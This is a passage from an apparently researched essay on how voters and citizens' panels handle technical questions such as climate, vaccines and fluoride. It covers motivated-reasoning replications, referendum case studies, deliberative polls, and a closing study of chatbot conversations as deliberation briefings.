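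Later attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, reported that one independent team, in Australia, had reproduced it, six had not, and three had found mixed results. The original researchers had objected that some of these studies used small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and his coauthors therefore consulted one of those researchers about the choice of sample, then ran the experiment on 2,355 people from a high-quality national panel, using gun control and four other divisive issues.

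Their participants were about 9 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy did not increase this bias. More numerate people were more accurate by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the bias was clear among people with below-average numeracy and close to zero among people with above-average numeracy. This is the reverse of the 2017 pattern, although the difference was not statistically significant.

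In one of the failed replications, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 Americans similar tables on vaccines, masks, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans read them about equally well. The parties' disagreement over COVID-19 vaccines therefore does not seem to have come from an inability to read unwelcome numbers.

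### Most scientific questions are less partisan than climate

Climate change may also be an unusual case. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres chose 17 statements on subjects that Americans expected to divide the parties, including vaccines, GM food, nuclear power and homeopathy. Two samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, rated how much they agreed with the statements. Opinions varied widely, but Democrats and Republicans gave very similar answers on most of the statements. Overall agreement with the scientific position had a correlation of about 0.37 with basic science knowledge and about −0.15 with conservative ideology.

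The researchers also measured what they call cognitive sophistication, which combined trick questions that punish a hasty answer, willingness to revise one's opinions, and resistance to profound-sounding nonsense. If identity-protective reasoning were common, more sophisticated Democrats and Republicans should move in opposite directions. That happened on three statements in the larger sample, about global warming, evolution and the Big Bang, and on none in the smaller one. The correlations for five of the statements show how different climate is from vaccines:

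| Statement | Democrats, smaller sample | Republicans, smaller sample | Democrats, larger sample | Republicans, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.40 | −0.16 |
| Evolution | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| Vaccine safety | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| GM food safety | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Nuclear power safety | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The 17 statements, two parties and two samples gave 68 cases. More sophisticated respondents were more likely to agree with the scientific position in 40 of them and less likely to in 6. The other 22 showed no clear relationship.

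This evidence also has weaknesses. Pennycook and colleagues decided which answer counted as scientific, and some of their topics, such as whether sexism explains the gender pay gap, are more open to dispute than vaccine safety. Almost half of the larger sample failed at least one attention check, and the researchers kept their answers. The researchers also chose 13 of the 17 statements because conservatives seemed more likely to hold the scientific view on them, partly to balance the known divisions over climate and evolution, so a different list would give a different count. The vaccine result is harder to dismiss because it was strong in both parties and both samples.

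### Why a correlation cannot show bias

Well-informed people could disagree more about climate change than less-informed people do without reasoning badly. Suppose Ann is 80% sure that humans have caused most recent warming, and Bob is 20% sure. Both read two independent reports by scientific academies that confirm it. Ann thinks an academy is four times as likely to publish such a report if the claim is true as if it is false, so the first report raises her confidence to 94% and the second to 98%. Bob thinks the academies would publish the same thing whatever the evidence, so he stays at 20%. The gap has grown from 60 points to 78, although both have followed the rules of probability. If Bob also reads commentators he trusts who dispute the claim, his confidence will fall below 20%.

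A survey of many people like Ann and Bob would find the most disagreement among those who had read the most, the same pattern as in Kahan's climate result. Bob's distrust might itself come from his politics. If so, the problem began when he decided whom to believe, and reasoning better about the reports would not fix it.

Experiments can similarly confuse party loyalty with reasonable doubt. A Republican who rejects a study supporting a gun ban may be defending his party, or what he has read before may give him good reason to suspect that one surprising study is wrong. *Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2021) points out that many experiments cannot distinguish these explanations, because party and earlier beliefs are correlated. In *Bayesian or biased?*, the same researchers measured people's changes in belief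 against an unbiased standard and found that more analytic people came closer to it.

*Polarized climate change beliefs* (2022), a US national study, applied this kind of test to climate change. It first reproduced the familiar correlation, with the widest political divide among the most scientifically literate. Researchers then had participants interpret climate evidence and tracked how their beliefs changed over repeated rounds. *Politicized climate science*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that politics strongly affected how people interpreted the evidence, but found little sign that literacy strengthened this effect or drove beliefs further apart.

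Giving voters better facts will do little good if educated people mainly use facts to defend the side they are already on. But if they disagree because they started from different beliefs and trust different sources, a source that both sides trust could bring them closer. The replications favour the second explanation, though the bias that Stagnaro and his coauthors measured would still slow any move towards agreement.

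### Opponents who overrate their knowledge

Ignorance plays a larger part on some other subjects, and the people who know least often don't realize how little they know. Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, tested people in the United States, France and Germany on science and genetics and asked them how well they understood GM food. The more strongly people opposed GM food, the lower they scored and the higher they rated their own understanding. The researchers found a similar pattern for gene therapy but not for climate change.

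Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022) extended the work to seven subjects with a strong scientific consensus, including vaccination, nuclear power and evolution, and to COVID-19 vaccines and masks. In *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*, they report that the strongest opponents of the consensus generally knew the least and rated their knowledge highest. The pattern was weaker on the subjects that most divide the political parties.

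This fits Pennycook's finding that knowledge matters more for vaccines and GM food than for climate. It is also a problem for the deficit view, because people who already think they understand vaccines have little reason to read a leaflet or ask a chatbot, so new information may mostly reach those who need it less. But a high self-rating could partly express strong feelings. Someone who is furious about GM food may say she understands it very well because a lower answer would sound like a concession.

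### Trust in scientists and health agencies

If people differ mainly in whom they trust, the level of trust in scientists matters as much as the level of knowledge. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), by Cologna, Mede and colleagues, drew on 71,922 people, whose average rating was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Trust was fairly high in most countries and low overall in none. People were more confident in scientists' competence than in their openness, with 78% considering scientists qualified to do important research but only 42% thinking that they pay attention to other people's views. Right-wing people trusted scientists less in the United States and several other Western countries, but in some other parts of the world left-wing people trusted them less.

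Americans' trust in scientists fell during the pandemic. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found that 87% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020 and 76% in October 2024. In the later survey, the figure was 88% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans.

Trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that recommends vaccines, has fallen further. KFF, a health policy research organisation, asks Americans whether they trust the CDC to give reliable information about vaccines. The share who trusted it at least a fair amount fell from 63% in September 2023 to 47% in January 2026.

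The latest part of that fall was steepest among Democrats and followed changes at the agency. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed every member of the committee that advises the CDC on them. That November, the CDC began stating on its website, contrary to the scientific consensus, that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence. People who trusted the CDC less after that may have been following the consensus more closely than the agency was. Falling trust harms public judgement only if the source deserved to be trusted, which a poll measuring trust alone cannot show. Doctors have kept much more of the public's confidence. In KFF's 2025 polls, more than four in five Americans trusted their own doctor for health information.

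### Party cues and the polls on policy

Few voters follow the details of climate research, but most know where their party stands and use its position as a cue. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2021) compared decades of US news coverage with opinion polls and found that Republican scepticism about climate change tended to grow after prominent Democrats spoke up for the issue in the news. Voters can take cues from the party they dislike as well as from their own, so a politician who campaigns for a scientific finding may turn some people against it. Researchers have also run experiments in which they tell people how many scientists agree, to try to give them a cue that is not tied to a party.

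Americans' views on school vaccine requirements became much more divided by party between 2019 and 2025. In 2019, Pew found that 82% of Americans thought healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend public school, including 79% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats. In Pew's autumn 2025 poll, overall support was 69%. Support had dropped to 52% among Republicans and was still 86% among Democrats.

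A loss of biological knowledge cannot explain a 27-point fall among Republicans in six years. During that time, party leaders and commentators attacked COVID-19 vaccine mandates, and many voters seem to have extended that opposition to vaccines their parents had accepted without argument. The cues voters received had changed, and perhaps their values had too. Pew's question makes values especially prominent because its alternative answer is that parents should be able to refuse vaccines even if this creates health risks for others.

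Wording probably affects the size of the divide too. In March 2025 the Harvard School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation asked more simply whether parents should have to vaccinate their children against diseases such as measles before sending them to school. In that poll, 68% of Republicans and 90% of Democrats agreed. The samples or the months between the polls may explain some of the difference from Pew's result, but a legislator who relied on only one poll could badly misjudge how Republican voters would react to a stricter law.

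The partisan divide on climate policy has widened mainly because Republicans have changed their minds about which energy sources to develop. In 2020, Pew found that 79% of Americans, including about two-thirds of Republicans, wanted the country to prioritize renewable sources such as wind and solar over fossil fuels. By spring 2025, the overall figure had fallen to 60%, and about two-thirds of Republicans wanted to prioritize oil, coal and natural gas, although the evidence that burning these fuels warms the planet had not weakened.

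## Referendums and ballot measures on technical questions

A referendum comes after weeks of argument and its result takes effect, whereas pollsters usually ask about a policy before anyone has campaigned hard against it. Americans have voted more than a thousand times on whether to add fluoride to drinking water, and since the 1950s social scientists have tried to explain why voters so often reject it.

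### Fluoride in drinking water

Fluoride reduces tooth decay, and Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding it to its water supply in 1945. Most major dental and medical associations soon supported the practice, but voters often rejected it. Chadwick, Lamia and Zaro-Moore, in a literature review for the CDC, report that voters rejected fluoridation in 59% of 1,009 referendums between 1950 and 1967, and in 64% of 150 between 1980 and 1988. In that second period, city councils and other governing bodies approved it about three times out of four.

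The comparison makes voters look more hostile to fluoride than they were. Councillors who receive angry letters about it often hand the decision to the public, so referendums tend to happen where opposition is strongest.

Early researchers blamed opposition to fluoridation on ignorance. Martin (1989), in *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy*, reviews their work, starting with a 1955 study in which fewer opponents than supporters had finished high school. But a later study found that the most and least educated people both favoured fluoridation, while people in the middle were more opposed. Another, covering more than 700 cities, found that the most educated communities had the most trouble adopting it. A rival theory was that people who felt powerless were using the vote to attack the establishment.

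Neither theory explains why opinion changed so much during campaigns. Early polls often showed large majorities for fluoride in towns that later voted against it. In the 1960s the political scientist Harvey Sapolsky suggested that campaigns confused people. Voters heard the American Dental Association recommend fluoride and the American Academy of Nutrition oppose it, could not tell which had more authority, and concluded that the experts disagreed, so leaving the water alone seemed safer. These voters faced Goldman's problem of the novice and the two experts.

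Martin objected that nearly all these researchers took the benefits of fluoridation for granted and looked for what was wrong with the voters. Some qualified scientists had criticised the original trials, and many opponents objected to compulsory medication, which is a question of values. Martin also treated scientific knowledge as socially negotiated, but that claim is much more contentious, and his point about values doesn't depend on it.

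The evidence on fluoridation has also changed since the first votes. Chadwick and her coauthors report that early evaluations found 50–70% less decay in children's permanent teeth, while later estimates ranged from 18% to 40%, probably because people now get fluoride from toothpaste and other sources. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program concluded, with moderate confidence, that fluoride above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children. The recommended level in American water is 0.7 milligrams per litre, and the programme could not determine whether that level has any such effect. A voter today who thinks the benefit no longer justifies fluoridation may have the facts right, unlike one who feared a communist plot in the 1950s.

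Portland, Oregon, rejected fluoridation in May 2013 by 60.7% to 39.3%, according to Ballotpedia's *Portland Drinking Water Fluoridation, Measure 26-151 (May 2013)*. Every newspaper in the city had endorsed the measure, but the Portland Mercury reported that the local chapter of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed it, which weakened the argument that fluoride would help children from minorities. The Los Angeles Times' *Portland voters reject floridated water* (2013) described a state dental survey, released shortly before the vote, that found less untreated decay than in 2002 and found Portland's children doing better in some respects than children in fluoridated towns. An opponent of the measure called the survey numbers a "big" factor. The fall in decay was relevant to whether Portland needed fluoride, but the comparison between towns was poor evidence because towns also differ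 in income and access to dentists.

Nobody ran an exit poll, so researchers have studied voting precincts. Curiel, Slade and colleagues (2019), in *Referendum opposition to fluoridation and health literacy*, compared precincts in Portland, Wichita and San Antonio. Where health literacy, the ability to understand and use medical information, was one standard deviation higher, support for fluoride was about 12 percentage points higher. The researchers note that a gain of that size would have reversed the defeats in Portland and Wichita.

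But the researchers did not test any voters. They predicted each precinct's health literacy from census data on education, income, age, ethnicity and language, using a 2003 national survey. A precinct with "high health literacy" was therefore one whose residents resembled people who had scored well in that survey, and their wealth or trust in dentists could have produced the same votes. The researchers acknowledge that even a real correlation between precincts would not show that the more literate people within each precinct were the ones voting yes.

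Hersch and Pelkowski (2013), in *Voter demand for fluoridated water*, also found more support for fluoridation in Portland and Wichita precincts with more college graduates. After they adjusted for social and economic differences, opposition seemed to come from the libertarian right and the environmental left. These groups probably disagree about most science, but both dislike having something added to their water.

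In recent votes on fluoridation, people have mostly kept whatever they already had. Brigham City, Utah, which had added fluoride since 1965, voted by a wide margin in 2023 to continue, according to ADA News' *Utah city defeats ballot measure to remove fluoride from drinking water*. VTDigger's *Rutland votes to keep fluoride in city water* (2024) reported that Rutland, Vermont, voted 2,031 to 1,334 in 2024 to keep its fluoride. Later that year, 58% of voters in Hillsboro, Oregon, advised against starting, according to the unofficial count in the City of Hillsboro's *Community Advisory Vote on Fluoridation* (2024). San Antonio is an exception, where 53% of voters agreed to start. Sapolsky's theory predicts the general pattern, but so would satisfaction with the existing water.

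State politicians have since taken some of these decisions away from local voters. IADR's *Fluoride tracker* (2026), from an association of dental researchers, lists statewide bans in Utah and Florida in 2025. Utah's ban overrode the choice Brigham City had made two years earlier.

### Swiss votes on climate and COVID-19

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a new law by collecting 50,000 signatures. After each vote, the polling institute gfs.bern surveys about 3,000 eligible voters for the government. As a result, much more is known about Swiss voters' reasons than about those of Portland's voters.

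In June 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected the CO2 Act, which would have raised the ceiling on an existing charge on heating fuels and added a tax on flights. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2021* (2021) found that most opponents gave financial reasons, yet 46% of them agreed that Switzerland should act more decisively against climate change. Turnout also mattered because two proposals to restrict pesticides on the same ballot brought out rural voters, many of whom opposed all three measures. Among people who placed themselves on the far right, 87% voted, compared with 62% on the far left.

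Some of the opposition on cost rested on a mistake. The University of St.Gallen's *Survey on the CO₂ Act* (2021), which covered 757 voters after the vote, reports that 57% of no voters and 45% of yes voters believed every air ticket would carry a new 120-franc tax. The tax would have been about 30 francs on flights within Europe, which make up around 80% of Swiss flights. Most people also did not know they were getting money back from the existing charge. Everyone had received about 87 francs the previous year through lower health insurance bills, but only 32% of yes voters and 23% of no voters thought they had.

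These errors could have decided the vote. People who voted No and were wrong about the flight tax made up about 29% of all voters (57% of 51.6%). If one in 18 of them had switched, the Act would have passed. It is unclear whether they would have, because the survey came after the vote and some people may have picked the higher figure to justify a decision they had made for other reasons. When Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues tested a similar correction in a 2022 study, telling Swiss residents how much money they were getting back in carbon tax rebates, support for the tax rose only modestly.

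The government then proposed a different law, the Climate and Innovation Act, which set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and funded new heating systems and technology without new taxes. In June 2023, 59.1% of voters approved it. The basic science had not changed in the two years between the votes, but the new law removed what opponents of the old one had complained about most. Turnout was also much lower in 2023, so the law's design may not explain the whole difference in results.

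Switzerland's COVID-19 Act, which gave the government legal powers and money to deal with the pandemic, survived three referendums with between 60% and 62% of the vote. In the first, in June 2021, yes voters tended to trust the government, the health office and its scientific task force. Some no voters feared compulsory vaccination, which the Act did not contain. Others feared that ministers would abuse their powers, which was a judgement about the people who would use the law, not a mistake about its text. By the third vote, in 2023, left and right had moved further apart, according to gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Juni 2023* (2023).

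### Carbon pricing in Washington State

Voters in Washington State rejected two carbon charges and then kept a third system that their legislature had already created.

| Vote | Question | Share in favour of carbon pricing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | A carbon tax, with cuts to other taxes | 40.7% |
| November 2018 | A carbon fee, spent largely on clean energy | 43.4% |
| November 2024 | Repeal of the state's carbon market | 62.0% |

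The economists Soren Anderson, Ioana Marinescu and Boris Shor studied the first two votes in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop US Melting the Poles?* They estimated that the campaigns cut support to about 20 percentage points below its level in surveys. Dislike of higher energy prices explained opposition in the average precinct, while ideology explained about 90% of the variation between precincts. Conservatives preferred the 2016 version, which returned the revenue through tax cuts, and liberals preferred the 2018 version, which spent it. People with the same beliefs about the climate could hold either preference.

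Cues were confusing in 2016, because some environmental groups declined to support the tax. In 2018 most of those groups supported the fee, and oil companies spent about $30 million opposing it. State law requires political advertisements to name their main donors, so voters had the kind of cue Lupia describes, and most still voted no. Some may not have noticed it, while others may have shared the oil companies' interest in cheap petrol.

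By 2024, drivers had experienced a carbon price. The governor had predicted that the carbon market would add pennies to the price of fuel, but at the first auction in 2023, permits sold for about $49 a tonne, or roughly 42 cents a gallon if sellers passed on the full cost. As with fluoride, voters kept the existing policy anyway, perhaps because repeal would also have ended the spending on transport and clean air that the permits paid for.

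### Labels on genetically modified food

California voters rejected mandatory labels for GM food in 2012, with 51.4% against. Polls that September had shown about 60% in favour. Oregon voters rejected a similar measure in 2014 by 837 votes out of 1.5 million.

The National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no sign that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than other foods. A voter who wanted labels because GM food causes cancer was relying on a false claim. But someone could accept that the food is safe and still want to know how farmers had produced it. Opponents of labels campaigned mainly on grocery bills, and there was no expert consensus on how much labels would raise them. A study commissioned by supporters estimated that labels would cost about $2 per person a year, while studies cited by opponents estimated several hundred dollars per family.

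### Estimating how informed voters would vote

In each of these votes some people were mistaken, but the result alone doesn't reveal how many votes their mistakes changed. The political scientist Larry Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, developed a way of estimating this for US presidential elections. His data came from national surveys in which interviewers rated how much each person knew about politics. He then fitted a model of roughly this form:

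probability of voting for a candidate = Φ[K × (a·X) + (1 − K) × (b·X)]

K is the person's knowledge, from 0 to 1, and X is background characteristics such as age, income, race and religion. The weights a describe how those characteristics relate to the vote among fully informed people, and the weights b do the same for completely uninformed people. Φ turns the total into a probability. Bartels predicted how each person would vote if fully informed by setting K to 1 and leaving X unchanged, then averaged the predictions over the electorate.

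An invented vote on a carbon tax shows why background has to be in the model:

| Group | Voters | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, less informed | 400 | 30% |
| Rural, well informed | 100 | 40% |
| Urban, less informed | 200 | 50% |
| Urban, well informed | 300 | 60% |

The tax gets 44% of the vote. Support is 55% among well-informed voters, but three-quarters of them live in cities, where the tax is more popular at every level of knowledge. If all rural voters supported the tax at the same rate as well-informed rural voters, and all urban voters at the same rate as well-informed urban voters, it would get 50%. Knowledge therefore accounts for 6 points of the 11-point difference, and where people live accounts for the other 5.

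Across six presidential elections, Bartels found that individuals' probabilities of voting for a candidate differed by about 10 percentage points on average from what his model predicted if they were fully informed. Many of these differences cancelled out, as Page and Shapiro would expect, but sitting presidents still did almost 5 points better, and Democrats almost 2 points better, than the model predicted for an informed electorate. Scott Althaus applied the method to policy opinions in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998). The shifts were often several points, enough to reverse the majority on some questions. Informed opinion was generally more liberal on social issues such as abortion and less favourable to a large role for government.

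The method's weakness is that knowledgeable people differ from others in ways that surveys don't measure. In the invented example, the well-informed rural voters might follow the news and like the tax because they trust the government. Teaching their neighbours the same facts would then change few votes, but the model would attribute the whole difference to knowledge. Adding more background questions helps only with the characteristics those questions cover.

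General political knowledge is also a poor substitute for the facts a particular ballot requires. A Swiss voter who can name every minister may still be wrong about the flight tax. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the political scientist Martin Gilens gave randomly chosen people specific facts, such as how little the United States spends on foreign aid, and found that the facts changed opinions even among people who already knew a lot about politics.

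### Official booklets and the Citizens' Initiative Review

Governments already try to supply such facts. The Swiss government sends every voter a booklet that explains each proposal and includes the arguments of its opponents. Oregon also mails a pamphlet to every household, but anyone who pays a fee or collects enough signatures can print an argument in it, and the state does not check whether the argument is true.

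An error in an official voting booklet can mislead the whole electorate. Before a 2016 Swiss vote on the taxation of married couples, the government told voters that about 80,000 two-earner couples paid more tax than they would if unmarried. The true figure was about 454,000. The proposal lost with 49.2% of the vote, and the Federal Supreme Court annulled the result in 2019. The court could act because every voter had received the same printed number and anyone could compare it with the corrected one.

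Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, adds another page to the pamphlet. Organisers choose about 20 voters at random, in proportions that match the state's population, and give them several days to question campaigners and experts on one ballot measure. The panel then writes a one-page statement with its main factual findings and the best arguments on each side. In the early reviews the page also showed how many panellists supported the measure. (Deliberative polls and climate assemblies use similar panels but usually do not write for voters.)

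John Gastil, Katherine Knobloch and colleagues tested the panel's statement on a 2010 measure to lengthen prison sentences for some repeat offenders, which 21 of the 24 panellists opposed. In an online experiment, they randomly assigned Oregon voters to read the panel's statement, the state's own explanation of the measure, a letter with no information about it, or nothing. About two-thirds of voters in the comparison groups supported the measure, compared with about 40% of those who read the panel's statement. Because one comparison group read the state's explanation, the effect did not come merely from reading something official. In a 2012 experiment on a corporate tax measure, voters who read the panel's statement did better than a control group on nine of ten factual questions.

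A shift of around 25 points is very large for one page of text, but it did not carry over to the election, where the sentencing measure passed with 57% of the vote. The experiment had people read the page just before answering, whereas many Oregonians had never heard of the review. Readers may also have taken their cue from the 21–3 vote without absorbing the findings. The 2012 results show that people can learn facts from such a page, but not that those facts change their votes.

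A panel also reviewed Oregon's GM labelling measure in 2014 and opposed it by 11 to 9. The final margin was only 837 votes, so the panel's statement could have changed the result, but so could almost anything else in the campaign.

### AI summaries of ballot measures

If Oregon printed an AI-written summary in its pamphlet, researchers could reasonably model a trial on the 2010 experiment. Everyone would see the same text, election officials and both campaigns could check it before printing, and researchers could compare it with the panel's page and the state's explanation. They would need to vary the stated author as well as the text, because voters might trust the same words more or less if they were attributed to a language model instead of 20 fellow citizens.

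By contrast, people who consult a chatbot each get their own answer, which may depend on how they phrased the question and what they seemed to believe. If a chatbot had told Swiss voters that all flights would carry a 120-franc tax, no court could have found the error by checking a booklet. But a voter who wondered about the flight tax could have asked the chatbot about it, which a printed page does not allow.

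Estimates of fully informed voting are even less useful for predicting a chatbot's effect, because they compare people whose knowledge comes from years of schooling and following the news. Ten minutes with a summary won't reproduce that knowledge. Precinct studies have a more basic problem, because election records don't show who used AI.

There is little direct evidence on ballot measures. Researchers have had chatbots argue for and against a 2024 Massachusetts proposal to legalise some psychedelic drugs, but this tests persuasion, not what voters learn when they ask for neutral help. To measure that learning, a study could offer randomly chosen voters a chatbot before a real referendum, give others the official booklet, and ask both groups after the vote what they believed and how they voted. It should include people who ignore the offer, because the Oregon review had its largest effect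 on voters whom researchers had told to read it.

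## Citizens' panels briefed by experts, and AI in the same role

Other governments run longer versions of Oregon's panels of about 20 voters. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies worldwide, and researchers at Stanford University have run over 150 deliberative polls. Both methods give a randomly selected group of people time and help to study a question that they would normally answer for a pollster in a few seconds. Organizers can therefore ask informed citizens directly for their views, which Bartels had to estimate.

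### How a panel works

A deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in the 1980s, begins with a random sample of citizens answering a questionnaire. The organisers then give everyone the same briefing, with arguments for and against each proposal, and divide them into small groups. Each group discusses the proposals and chooses questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. The participants then answer the original questionnaire again. They don't have to agree. The result is the difference between the two sets of answers.

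A citizens' assembly also chooses its members by lottery and has them question experts, but it usually lasts several weekends or longer. The members write recommendations together and vote on them. This gives a government specific proposals to adopt or reject, though some members may go along with a proposal just to help the group finish.

### The 2021 climate poll

In September 2021, Fishkin's team held a deliberative poll called "America in One Room: Climate and Energy". A nationally representative sample of 962 people deliberated, while a control group of 661 only filled in the questionnaires (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*). The deliberators met by video in 104 groups, with a program instead of a human moderator. The program kept a queue of speakers, limited each turn to 45 seconds, prompted quiet members and intervened when someone was uncivil.

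Opinions shifted significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, almost always towards doing more about climate change, while the control group's views barely changed. The share who agreed that human emissions cause rising temperatures went from 35% to 54% among Republicans and from 92% to 94% among Democrats. Republican support for eliminating emissions from coal, ideally by 2035, rose from 24% to 53%, and Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear plants. Fishkin and his colleague Larry Diamond also report, in Persuasion's *Is the Climate Crisis Just Too Hot for Us to Handle?*, that the average score on factual questions rose from 62% to 78%.

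After deliberating, the parties still disagreed about deadlines. Ono (2021), in *Deliberative Approach to Energy and Climate Challenges Shows How to Bring Americans Together*, written for one of the project's partners, gives these final levels of support:

| Statement | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human emissions cause rising temperatures | 94% | 76% | 54% |
| Eliminate emissions from coal, ideally by 2035 | 88% | 69% | 53% |
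| Reach net zero emissions by 2050 | 85% | 70% | 39% |
| End sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2035 | 71% | 44% | 23% |

The 19-point rise among Republicans in the first row is striking because Kahan had found that answers to this kind of question depend much more on party than on knowledge. Perhaps they found it easier to change their minds among strangers from both parties than Kahan's oil refinery worker would have among his coworkers. The poll can't show which part of the process mattered, though, because every deliberator got the briefing, the discussion and the experts.

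The control group also gives a weaker comparison than it would in an ordinary randomised trial. The researchers drew the two groups as separate samples from the same survey panel and weighted them to match. Deliberators had to agree to a weekend of discussion, and people who accept such an invitation may be more willing than most to change their minds.

A year later, shortly before the 2022 congressional elections, the researchers asked both groups how much climate change mattered to their vote and which party they wanted to control Congress. Taking part had no strong effect by itself on party preference. But among those who had deliberated, people who cared more about climate change were considerably more likely to want a Democratic Congress. This link was almost absent in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that deliberation helped people vote in line with their policy views.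 They found no such effect for crime, which the groups had not discussed.

This is suggestive, but the researchers measured how much people cared about climate after the deliberation, and the deliberation may have changed who cared. Deliberators and controls who gave the same answer may therefore have been different kinds of people. The organisers were also asked at a webinar whether participants go back to their old views when they go home, and answered in Stanford University's *America in One Room Climate and Energy* that they do "to some degree".

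### What France and Britain did with their assemblies' proposals

President Emmanuel Macron set up the French Citizens' Convention for Climate after the yellow vest protests, which had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members had to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". According to CESE, the official council that organised the convention, the members worked for more than eight months and produced 149 proposals.

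*Deliberating on Climate Action* records that Macron committed to 146 of the proposals. He later retreated, saying that a text was not "the Bible or the Koran" just because 150 citizens had worked on it. The broadcaster DW reported in 2021 that the government's climate bill contained about 40% of the proposals. The government also dropped a promised referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution.

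Over a longer period, the convention had more influence than that suggests. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, found that France had implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in modified form. The government can therefore claim to have acted on 71%, while critics can count only the 20% it didn't modify. The government preferred incentives to regulations, and detailed proposals to vague ones. Some of the ideas had not been part of the political debate before the convention.

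The head of government made no such promise to Britain's assembly. Six parliamentary committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met over six weekends in early 2020 to decide how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. According to the Department of Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), the government held seven briefings on the results, which more than 400 officials attended. In July 2021, the House of Commons BEIS Committee complained in *Climate Assembly UK* (2021) that the government's promises, including one to answer the recommendations point by point, had not led to sufficient action.

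According to an LSE commentary, the design was at fault because the assembly had no mandate from the ministers who would have to act. Alan Renwick argued in written evidence to Parliament that an assembly exists to assist government rather than replace it, but that ministers should give reasons for each proposal they reject. That seems a fair standard for technical policy questions. A minister who thinks a proposal puts too much of the cost on rural drivers can say so, and voters can then see whether the disagreement is about facts or values.

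In a more recent British study, *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies*, Yuille, Broad and colleagues (2026) recruited a panel of 40 people who met over two years. Members said what changes they would accept in heating, travel, shopping and food. The researchers ran those choices through their energy system models, showed members the consequences, and let them revise their choices. By the end, 84% supported cutting the UK's energy demand by at least 37% between 2025 and 2050. Their support depended on governments doing their part, for example by helping with the upfront cost of heat pumps, and an ordinary survey question about heat pumps would have missed most of those conditions.

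### Objections to the panels

Randomly selected panels are still partly self-selected, because most people can refuse to join. Fabre, Apouey and colleagues (2021), in *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate?*, found the French members broadly representative but somewhat more favourable to climate policies at the start than the general public. The British organisers reduced this problem by matching their members to the population on concern about climate change as well as on age and other characteristics, although no organiser can match a panel to the population on willingness to give up six weekends.

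The briefing is a harder problem because whoever writes it decides which options the members consider. The 2021 American poll presented arguments on both sides of each proposal, but participants discussed ways to reach net zero. The French and British assemblies also started from targets that politicians had already chosen. Observers of the French convention reported in *Deliberating on Climate Action* that experts contributed heavily and that the emphasis on consensus left little room for dissent.

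Organisers reply that they include experts with opposing views and publish the briefing, so critics can look for errors and omissions. This is a real safeguard, as the Swiss tax case showed, but it works only if somebody finds the error in time. Until then, all the members share the error, and Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem implies that adding more members won't help.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that if a panel's members change their minds because of what they learn, many people outside it will disagree with the result and could accept it only by deferring to strangers. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the panel shows what the public would think under good conditions, and that news coverage can pass on its reasons. Neither reply gives a sceptic much reason to accept the result, and Oregon's printed statements suggest that passing on a panel's reasons works better in experiments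 than in elections. The French case is more encouraging, because Fabre and colleagues found majority public support for all but one of the convention's measures.

Their more ambitious reply is to let everyone deliberate. The automated moderator can in theory handle any number of groups, so a whole country could hold such discussions before an election. But millions of people would have to give up a weekend, and few would do so if Downs was right that individual voters gain little from studying politics.

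### Replacing the briefing with a chatbot

Talking to a chatbot is much less demanding than joining a citizens' panel. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested whether it changes opinions in the way deliberation does. They recruited 4,088 Americans and gave each a topic from one of four earlier deliberative polls. The topics covered 65 proposals, including some from the 2021 climate poll. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest, a control group, talked to a model about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade. The discussions averaged about ten minutes.

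For each proposal, the researchers calculated how far average support had moved on a scale from 0 to 10 after the AI conversations, and how far it had moved in the original poll. The proposals that gained the most support in the polls also tended to gain the most from the conversations. If there were no real relationship, a match that close would occur about 2% of the time for the questions on US politics and 1% of the time for the questions on how chatbots should behave. The researchers found no such relationship in the control group.

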